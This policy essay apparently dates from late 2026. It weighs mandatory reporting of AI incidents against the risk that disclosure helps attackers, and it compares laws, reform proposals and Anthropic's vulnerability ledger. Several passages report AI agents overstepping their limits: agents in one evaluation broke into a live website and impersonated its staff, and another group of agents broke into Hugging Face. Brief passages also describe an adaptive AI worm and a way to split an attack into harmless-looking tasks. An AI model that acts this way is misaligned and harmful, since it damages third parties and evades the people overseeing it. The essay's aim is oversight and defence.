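| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
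| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SEC rule | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors and the public | Depends on the SEC's enforcement action |
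| State breach laws | Organisations whose data a breach exposes | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Varies by state |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Covered critical infrastructure organisations | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Subpoenas, court action and possible loss of federal contracts |
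| White House task force's demand | AI developers | An AI incident | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design in October | No fine set by statute |
| China's 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI and synthetic media services | Unlawful content or misuse by users | "Timely" for synthetic media | Internet regulator and other authorities | Depends on other Chinese laws |

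## The case for a wider duty to report incidents

Developers see incidents that nobody else can see, and they often have reasons to keep quiet about them, even though other people could prevent harm if they knew. A developer that volunteers an honest account attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, so companies will not reliably report incidents until the law requires all of them to. This is a good case for requiring companies to report, in confidence, what their own agents do, including near misses. The case for requiring them to report customers' misuse is weaker, because developers see less of it and most of their alarms are false.

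### How often companies stay silent

Developers usually hold the only records of what agents do inside their own systems, but they see only part of most misuse. A duty to report misuse would also have to start later, once a human investigator had confirmed an attack. Otherwise companies would send the authorities the names of thousands of innocent customers.

A company may choose not to report an incident because a report can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to other companies that can fix the same weakness. Fischer and Presta note that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report after a breakout. Companies also differ in what they publish about their procedures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers and found that OpenAI had described response plans with rules for escalating an incident and staff on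 call, but it found no information about how Google DeepMind would report a serious incident.

Yet some organisations have disclosed incidents without a legal duty to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They also tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they returned to the live site twice. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

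Neely thinks each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish. The same pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's quick admission in July, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A company doesn't face this pressure when no outsider has noticed the incident.

Published cases also cannot show how many companies kept incidents quiet. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face case quickly led developers to identify similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Those firms may not have known about the incidents until OpenAI's announcement prompted a useful search, or they may have known and said nothing. The public record does not show how many incidents were of each kind.

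Prompt incident reports give governments time to warn others who share a vulnerability, a point the Carnegie Endowment (2022) made about ordinary cyberattacks. News coverage is a poor substitute because officials may have technical questions that only the victim can answer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also lists longer-term uses for reports, such as improving systems, spotting new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers.

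Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. If one publishes all ten, and the other publishes none but outsiders discover two, the first will look five times as dangerous on the public record.

Customers can push companies to disclose by treating silence as a bad sign when everyone knows there is something to disclose, as with a restaurant that does not display its hygiene grade. But outsiders cannot tell a developer that had no control incidents from one that hid them or never looked. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the disadvantage of reporting honestly, although the company with the best monitoring might still report the most.

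Arnold and Llerena do not measure this penalty. The EU's investigation of OpenAI followed the company's own report, which is consistent with such a penalty, although OpenAI might have fared better with a fuller report.

### What older reporting duties achieved

The clearest numerical evidence comes from US state laws that make organisations tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in identity theft reports between states with and without a law, using Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009. The paper estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Earlier versions of the study, with fewer years of data, had found little or no effect.

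The true benefit may be larger, because people who receive a notice may be more likely to spot and report identity theft. But a breach notice goes to the person at risk, who can watch a bank account or freeze a credit file. The comparison with AI incidents is therefore only partial, because an official who receives a confidential report still has to work out who is in danger and warn them. Breach laws may also improve security by embarrassing companies, and a confidential system would lose most of that effect. The study therefore supports notifying victims more than it supports notifying an authority.

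Aviation offers a better model for near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report such events. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally waive the penalty, but not for a crime or an accident.

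The AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents, but notes that AI differs in important ways. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in aviation came from near-miss reports, because the reporting system covered the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and because aircraft, training and traffic control improved over the same decades.

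Confidentiality would also be harder for AI companies. There are many thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Because NASA's system is voluntary, its success is better evidence for legally protecting people who report than for requiring reports. Aviation combines this system with mandatory reports of accidents and certain malfunctions. Dixon and Frase (2024) looked at several other sectors in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* and recommended a similar mixture for AI.

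A duty to report can cover events that harm nobody, as it does in nuclear power. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cites a US plant whose operator had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. The regulator has also used incidents to make rules for the whole industry. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules in 1980, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the regulator placed at least two inspectors at every plant. However, the regulator would have learned of both accidents without a reporting duty, so they mainly show the value of investigating incidents properly.

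### The circular trigger in present laws

Arnold and Llerena find that the reporting rules in the three state AI laws are circular. If an incident has caused no serious harm, a developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. But a developer usually has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or what that implies about the risk. It therefore needs the information the report is supposed to reveal before it can know whether it has to report.

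The July break-in followed this pattern. The best evidence that the agents tried to deceive anyone came from a later outside investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara.

The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois reduces the problem only slightly, because a developer still has to reach a view about deception and catastrophic risk. A law could instead base the duty to report on facts that a company can establish within hours, such as an agent entering a system outside its limits or using a password that nobody gave it. Officials could then help work out what those facts mean.

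A better reporting trigger would not ensure a good investigation. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

### Three proposals for reform

Before the incidents of 2026, Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a reporting system for threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena wrote days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published its seven recommendations two months later.

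| | Ortega | Arnold and Llerena | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Publicly released frontier models | Released models and those used only internally | Includes models in training, testing and internal use |
| Trigger | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's own safety argument | Information likely to change the public's or government's view of the risks, even before harm occurs | Incidents and near misses |
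| Timing | Within 24 hours of discovery | Rapid for the most severe events; otherwise periodic, or a short notice with details later | Early, encouraged by legal protection |
| Content | Events leading up to the incident, its effects and the response | The test environment, safeguards, earlier warnings, detection and remaining risks | Based on data that the law tells developers to preserve, with more reliable evidence of which agent acted |
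| Follow-up | Agency finds the cause and can order all relevant developers to improve | Investigative powers, outside auditors and sharing with capable agencies | Independent investigation of serious cases, checks on repairs and lessons for the industry |

Ortega's trigger depends on what Ortega calls a national security case, a document in which the developer argues, with evidence, before releasing a model that it does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without security expertise to attack a power grid. If the developer then finds a customer getting such help, the claim is false and the developer must report the incident. Because the developer does most of the thinking in advance, its staff can decide quickly whether to report.

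The alternative is to ask whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, as an OECD definition does. Ortega objects that the staff on call may be unable to judge this, for instance if an attack involves a water plant and none of them understands water systems. The same objection applies to near misses, which also require someone to judge what might have happened. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by listing examples, as the aviation and nuclear rules do.

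Ortega's system would have missed most of the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Ortega does note that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use. Arnold and Llerena's trigger clearly covers the break-in, which was unexpected, involved advanced hacking and exposed a security failure. GovAI's recommendations would also cover the warnings of May and June. A report in early June might have led an official to ask why agents were still using the message board. But the staff who saw the warnings did not consider them urgent, so they might not have reported them even under these recommendations.

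Arnold and Llerena think deadlines could be relaxed for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, so that the company can concentrate on repairs. Such a delay would have been harmful in July, when other firms found their own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. An early notice with a full report later would avoid most of the conflict between making repairs and warning others. Ortega would allow 24 hours for a brief account, which is within the range of older rules. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment.

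The proposals also differ in how much power they give the government afterwards. An agency that can order every relevant developer to change its procedures, as Ortega wants, can spread a mistaken repair as quickly as a good one. Under GovAI's proposal, independent investigators would examine serious cases, developers would write plans to fix the failures, and someone would check that they follow the plans. EU law does not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Arnold has since said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI, the legal research institute where Arnold works, and has asked for powers to investigate serious incidents.

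The strongest combination would use the scope and independent investigations proposed by GovAI, Ortega's first deadline, and Arnold and Llerena's later, fuller report. Congress could add such rules to the proposed FRONTIER Act, which already includes incident reporting, independent audits, emergency powers and limits on some state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

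Even the combined version would leave a gap, because it relies mainly on reports from frontier developers. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models running on local machines could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one computer to the next. If someone released a similar worm, no frontier developer would have a record of the attack, and the authorities would depend on victims and outside researchers to report it.

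### Cost and trivial reports

Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the Trump administration wants incident reporting that is "not overly burdensome". He was discussing rules on data breaches and ransomware, which can affect many thousands of organisations. There are far fewer frontier developers, and the largest can easily complete a short form. Investigating an incident costs more than reporting it, and a careful company would do much of the investigation anyway. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover more kinds of incident if it requires little information about each one.

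Duplication is a better reason to worry about cost, since a developer may soon have to satisfy reporting rules from three states, the EU and possibly federal officials. Ellis (2021), in *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*, proposed a single federal duty to report ordinary breaches, with incentives to report while the government can still help. A common form for AI incidents would similarly let a company write one account for several authorities. OpenAI also asks for harmonised rules on developers' transparency and accountability in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

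Another worry is that a broad duty would bury officials in trivial reports. The number of reports depends largely on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's agents took roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, but one report could have covered all of them. Developers could report minor near misses together every three months and serious ones separately. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency drop a type of event from the rules once people understand it well.

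Some reports that look trivial become useful in bulk. Hoefer explains that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, not just what failed once in an accident. But someone has to read the reports, and if the researchers who suspect thousands of escapes in the summer of 2026 are right, even a list with one line for each escape would be a lot of work for a small office.

### Reasons not to look

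A company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less carefully. Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a similar reason to claim as little as possible in their national security cases, so that fewer events could contradict them. Ortega suggests that an agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The agency would then have to judge a long technical argument before every release, which is a much larger task than receiving reports.

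Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that finding a problem is less risky for them. Both measures would help, but minimum standards cannot make staff curious about an odd alert. Reports from employees, victims and outside evaluators would add another check, because a company that ignored a problem might still have to explain itself later. A law could also make it an offence to miss an incident that reasonable monitoring would have caught.

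### Reports as evidence in court

Lawyers may remove the most useful parts of a report if a plaintiff or prosecutor could later use it against the company. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets conditions such as prompt, truthful reporting. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining them with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

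A safe harbour can protect either the report or the conduct it describes. Suppose OpenAI's agents had destroyed Hugging Face's data. If the law protected only the report, Hugging Face could still sue and ask a court for OpenAI's internal records, but if it also shielded OpenAI from liability for the incident, Hugging Face might have to bear the loss despite having done nothing wrong. Protecting only the report is therefore fairer when an incident harms outsiders. Broader protection, like aviation's, could suit near misses. Neither should cover reckless conduct or a false report.

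Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would probably only partly reassure a company's lawyers, because agencies could change their policies later and a federal request would not stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing.

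### Agencies that cannot act

Arnold and Llerena concede that reports burden society and bring it almost no benefit if they stay in a state office with little authority. They want states to pass important information to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use. They also suggest that agencies hire outside auditors and draw on the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute.

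A regulator can order repairs, but companies may tell it less than they would tell a body like NASA, which cannot force anyone to change. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares the two arrangements using case studies from nine safety-critical industries. The US could have a regulator for serious incidents and a separate body for near misses, but developers would then need clear rules on which one to tell.

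This is the hardest objection to answer in the United States, where the federal reporting process was still being designed in October. The EU's experience is more encouraging, since the AI Office read OpenAI's report closely enough to find it inadequate. A new reporting duty would need funding for reviewers with similar skills. Without them, its main benefit would be a dated record for investigators to consult after a worse incident.

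### Security standards instead of reports

Some critics would rather prevent incidents than collect reports about them. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in. It calls for new laws to close gaps in existing ones and stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) also think established security controls and policies can largely contain the risks.

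At a House subcommittee hearing on 2 December, Democrats signalled that they wanted to investigate AI companies and pass new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, reports that subcommittee members indicated that existing legislation might be enough.

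Better standards would probably prevent more harm than better reports, at least for hacking tests. But the relevant standards had existed for years by July, and one of the world's best-funded AI companies had not followed them. Officials cannot enforce a standard without knowing who is breaking it, and an incident report is one of the few ways they could find out. Even Thallam, who blames the failures on faulty test environments, suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Standards for test environments would also have done little about the Medicare agent, which needed internet access for its task.

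### Telling the victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does advise developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it mostly covers what happens inside the developer. None of GovAI's seven recommendations is specifically about warning victims. Arnold and Llerena come closer, since they want to know how quickly a developer alerted the people affected and want governments to be able to warn other vulnerable companies.

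Victims often need the information sooner than a regulator does. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know that a tip was false before they spent time on it. A separate duty could require developers to contact an affected organisation as soon as they identify it, even if they do not yet understand why the agent acted. They would give it the times, accounts and systems involved so that it could search its own records.

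The victims of an incident are also the party most likely to sue the company. A safe harbour that covered only reports to the government would not remove that risk, so companies would still have a reason to delay telling victims unless the law set a deadline for that too.

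## When publishing an incident helps attackers

Publishing an incident helps attackers when it reveals a weakness that they can still exploit and defenders cannot quickly fix. This risk can justify withholding technical details, usually for a limited time. It rarely justifies keeping the whole incident secret, because a company can tell victims and officials what they need to know without making it public.

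### What a report can give away

Publishing an incident is most clearly dangerous when it reveals an unfixed flaw. If OpenAI had published the flaw in its package service in July 2026 instead of reporting it to JFrog, which makes the software, anyone could have tried the same attack on JFrog's other customers before a fix was available.

A report can also show what defenders look for and what they miss. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign says that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which hints at what the company's monitoring notices. It also describes how the operators posed as employees of security companies and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Other attackers could copy these methods, though other developers could also use the description to check their own safeguards.

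A report that explains how someone got into a named organisation can also put that organisation at risk, because others may try the same route before it has finished its repairs. Anthropic found that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to prepare for attacks on particular targets by collecting similar information from bug-bounty submissions, in which researchers tell companies about flaws in return for a reward.

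### What secrecy costs

Keeping an incident secret leaves other organisations open to the same attack. Some may already be victims without knowing it, and they need information from outside to find out. Security researcher Aitel (2004) objected to comparing computer security with physical security because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks them.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claims, such as that it contained an incident quickly or that an attack depended heavily on AI. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between withholding information to protect a system and withholding it to stay ahead of competitors, and a developer may have both motives. Because a developer can easily describe a commercial decision as a security measure, one that cites security should have to explain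 what an attacker could do with the withheld detail and for how long.

### Swire's model

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to work out when programmers are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" applies instead. Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, considered how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Treating each as high or low gives four cases, shown here with an example of each.

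| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: facts that everyone can already find | Open source: program code that outside experts can check for mistakes |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of a base's hidden traps | Information sharing: an unfixed flaw in software that thousands of businesses use |

Publishing makes sense in the open source case but not in the military case. Many of the hardest decisions about AI incidents belong to the information sharing case, because the same details would help both attackers and defenders.

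Swire thought secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects military bases, because attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first intruder, but afterwards everyone knows where it is. Intruders can walk past the camera many times without noticing it, so it stays useful for much longer.

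Keeping a filter's rules secret won't help an AI company for long, because an attacker sees each refusal and can reword the request until one gets through. Secrecy is more useful for a system that compares an account's activity over several weeks. The attacker learns nothing until the company bans the account, and even then may not know which activity led to the ban. A company therefore has a good reason to keep secret which account activity it looks for. It has less reason to hide how often its filters fail, since an attacker can't use a failure rate to work out which requests will succeed.

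Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, nobody can warn the friendly ones without also informing attackers, and nobody can order every user to install a defence. Popular software meets these conditions, so its flaws usually have to become public eventually. The conditions don't hold for test environments at frontier AI companies, because there are few such companies and an authority could warn them all privately.

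The main difficulty is putting the model into practice. The security blog *Shostack + Friends* praised the paper but argued that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allows. The model also ranks each effect only as high or low, so when both are high it does not show which is larger, and the decision depends on that.

### How many systems owners must fix

An invented example shows how large the benefit of publishing has to be. Suppose 10,000 systems have the same flaw. If nobody publishes the details, attackers breach 2% of the systems, or 200. If someone does, owners fix a share *f* of the systems, but attackers also learn from the details and breach 8% of the rest.

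Publishing reduces the number of breaches only if (1 − *f*) × 8% is less than 2%, so owners must fix more than 75% of the systems. If they fix 60%, attackers breach 8% of the remaining 4,000, and the total rises from 200 to 320. If they fix 80%, attackers breach 8% of the remaining 2,000, and the total falls from 200 to 160.

The threshold depends on how much publication raises the breach rate. If the rate only doubled, from 2% to 4%, publication would help once owners had fixed more than half of the systems. If attackers were already using the flaw to breach 6% of systems, it would help once owners had fixed more than a quarter. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger when attackers are already using a flaw.

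Even when publication reduces total breaches, some owners are worse off. If owners fix 80% of the systems, they prevent the 160 breaches those 8,000 systems would have suffered, but breaches among the other 2,000 rise from 40 to 160. Owners with the staff to act quickly benefit, while those harmed probably include many small organisations like the dental practice.

A delay can help both groups. In the case where immediate publication would lead to 320 breaches, suppose the software's maker first releases a fix without explaining the flaw. Within a month, 70% of owners install it, and attackers breach 50 systems. The maker then publishes the details, and half of the remaining 3,000 owners install the fix. Attackers breach 8% of the 1,500 systems still without it, or 120, for a total of 170. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could work out the flaw from the fix, as AI models increasingly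 can.

There is some evidence that publishing details helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. This supports limited over full disclosure, but it does not show that silence is safer than either, because the study compared only two ways of disclosing.

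Publication often leads to no known attack. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. The true number could be higher, since victims miss many attacks. Attackers also have many other flaws to choose from, so this low rate does not show what would happen if someone published a dangerous flaw with no fix.

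### Indicators in Anthropic's threat reports

Indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, are often safer to publish than flaws. Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign contained no such indicators. By then the attackers could see they had lost their accounts, so publishing their old server addresses would probably have taught them little.

Other organisations could have gained much more, because Anthropic could warn only the targets it knew about, and it saw only the part of the operation that went through Claude. If the group had also attacked organisations without using Claude, a list of addresses might have helped them discover the attacks. In terms of the invented example, publication would hardly have raised the breach rate, so even a small benefit would have justified it.

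Anthropic did not explain in its report why it left the indicators out. It could have had good reasons, such as protecting a police investigation or a victim's identity. Some indicators would also have been of limited use. The group relied mainly on freely available security tools, so a fingerprint of one of them would have matched many legitimate testers. The addresses of servers the group controlled would have been more distinctive.

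Anthropic's September 2026 report is more useful to defenders. It names the Russian-speaking espionage group's malware and has a section for the group's indicators of compromise. It also gives details such as the aliases of one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate and the web address of a shop that sold stolen card data.

Because the Russian-speaking group could rebuild its malware quickly, fingerprints are less useful for stopping its next attack. They remain useful for finding earlier attacks, because the group usually cannot change the records that past victims have kept. Descriptions of the group's methods should stay useful for longer than fingerprints, since inventing a new way of reaching hotel guests is harder than rebuilding a file.

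Indicators have limits even when companies share them freely. Jisc, which supports technology in British universities and colleges, notes that there seem to be far more threats than appear on any shared or commercial list. An organisation that finds no match therefore cannot conclude that nobody has attacked it.

### Anthropic's ledger of unfixed flaws

Software flaws usually go through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which gives the maker time to prepare a fix before the details become public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies this approach to flaws in open-source software and in other software the company has permission to test.

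Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of these flaws that does not reveal what they are. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code. According to Anthropic's dashboard, when the company later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same code.

This method proves only that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time it published the hash, not that the flaw is real or serious, or that Anthropic has listed every flaw it knows about. The ledger is also a good check only if it is kept up to date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the ledger in May 2026 and did not update it until about the start of September.

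*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger listed 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and had yet to report 193. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

That figure is probably too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream", meaning that a fix arrived after Anthropic reported the flaw (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6% in May. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own products with Anthropic's models and fixed privately.

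Even 12% is far below the 75% in the invented example. A maintainer's fix also protects only the users who install it. If Anthropic published all the details now, it would give attackers a list of flaws that most users could not repair.

But many of the unfixed entries may be useless to attackers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers with a warning that they might contain false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault.

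Secrecy also becomes less useful the longer a flaw remains unfixed, because other people, including attackers, can find it independently. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, for which the security company AISLE had provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity presents this as a sign that others are finding the same flaws, but some duplicates could be repeated entries from Anthropic's own searches.

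Human work limits how quickly flaws can be reviewed and repaired. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. AI does not yet remove the need for human work on repairs. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex vulnerabilities and found a low success rate. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check their repairs.

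Deadlines are difficult to set under these conditions. A strict deadline would expose users whenever volunteers could not keep up with the reports, but without one, a software maker could ignore a serious flaw indefinitely. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its deadlines, according to VulnCheck. That is reasonable when the maintainer is an overworked volunteer, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a delay has gone on too long. As a compromise, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because of the "avalanche" of reports, according to Cornelißen. It still accepts reports of the most serious flaws in private because secrecy protects users most in those cases.

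### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about the weaknesses but did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they found them. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

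The case for withholding the details is strong because these weaknesses are hard to fix. They are in the mathematics, so a software update cannot repair an affected algorithm, and its users have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards, even after speeding up the work. If they published their methods now, almost nobody could switch in time.

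Defenders also need fewer details than they would for an ordinary flaw, because the advice is to adopt the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. The switch is somewhat urgent because replacing an algorithm will not protect data that someone has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later.

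However, the lack of details also caused problems. On 2 December, US agencies said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Speculation followed, including fears that banks and much of the internet were only days or weeks from becoming vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Some of the confusion came from unrelated papers in which Anthropic had described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

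The companies could have prevented some of this by publishing their reassurance on the same day as the government's warning. They could also have said whether the weaknesses broke any algorithm completely or only made it somewhat easier to attack. That detail would have helped a bank decide how urgently to act. But skilled attackers might also have used it to judge how promising a search for the weaknesses was, so the companies may have had a good reason to leave it out.

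Anthropic was much more open when the danger was smaller. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so outside experts could examine both without putting anyone at risk.

Outsiders can sometimes check an attack easily. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that if an attack is complete, like the one on HAWK, a researcher can share the code so that anyone can see it recovers secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to check, and may require a formal proof and experts to confirm that the proof shows the right thing.

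A company could demonstrate a complete break without revealing its method. A trusted expert would create a new key pair and give the company only the public key, and the company would return the secret key. For the December findings, the public has to rely on governments. The Record reported that the UK's NCSC had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, after a briefing from the US government. This confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented or badly exaggerated the result, but it does not let anyone else judge how serious the result is.

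The companies also said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but this is harder to check because they withheld the dates. In the same statement, they defended their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy can only delay adversaries. The companies could publish hashes of their findings now, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and promise to reveal the descriptions and dates after the most important systems have switched.

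### Sharing without exposing

Companies can share information about an incident in several ways that keep some of it from attackers, but each creates an opportunity to abuse the secrecy.

| Method | What stays secret | Who could abuse this | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report to an authority | The whole report, from the public | The company could omit its mistakes; officials could ignore a warning or use a flaw for spying | Penalties for false reports; outside review of how officials respond |
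| Indicators to defenders | How the company found the attacker, and who the victims were | The company could favour its own customers; a recipient could leak the list | Open rules for joining; recipients can test the indicators on their own records |
| Delayed publication | The details, until a set date | The company could keep postponing | A date that only an outsider can extend; a published hash |
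| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The flaw, until a fix or deadline | The software's maker could put off the repair | A firm deadline; a neutral coordinator who can grant more time |
| Aggregate figures | The individual incidents | The company could choose flattering definitions | Shared definitions; an auditor who can see the records |
| Outside investigators with full access | Whatever they agree to leave out | The company could choose friendly investigators or limit their questions | A regulator that appoints them; a public list of what they could not examine or publish |

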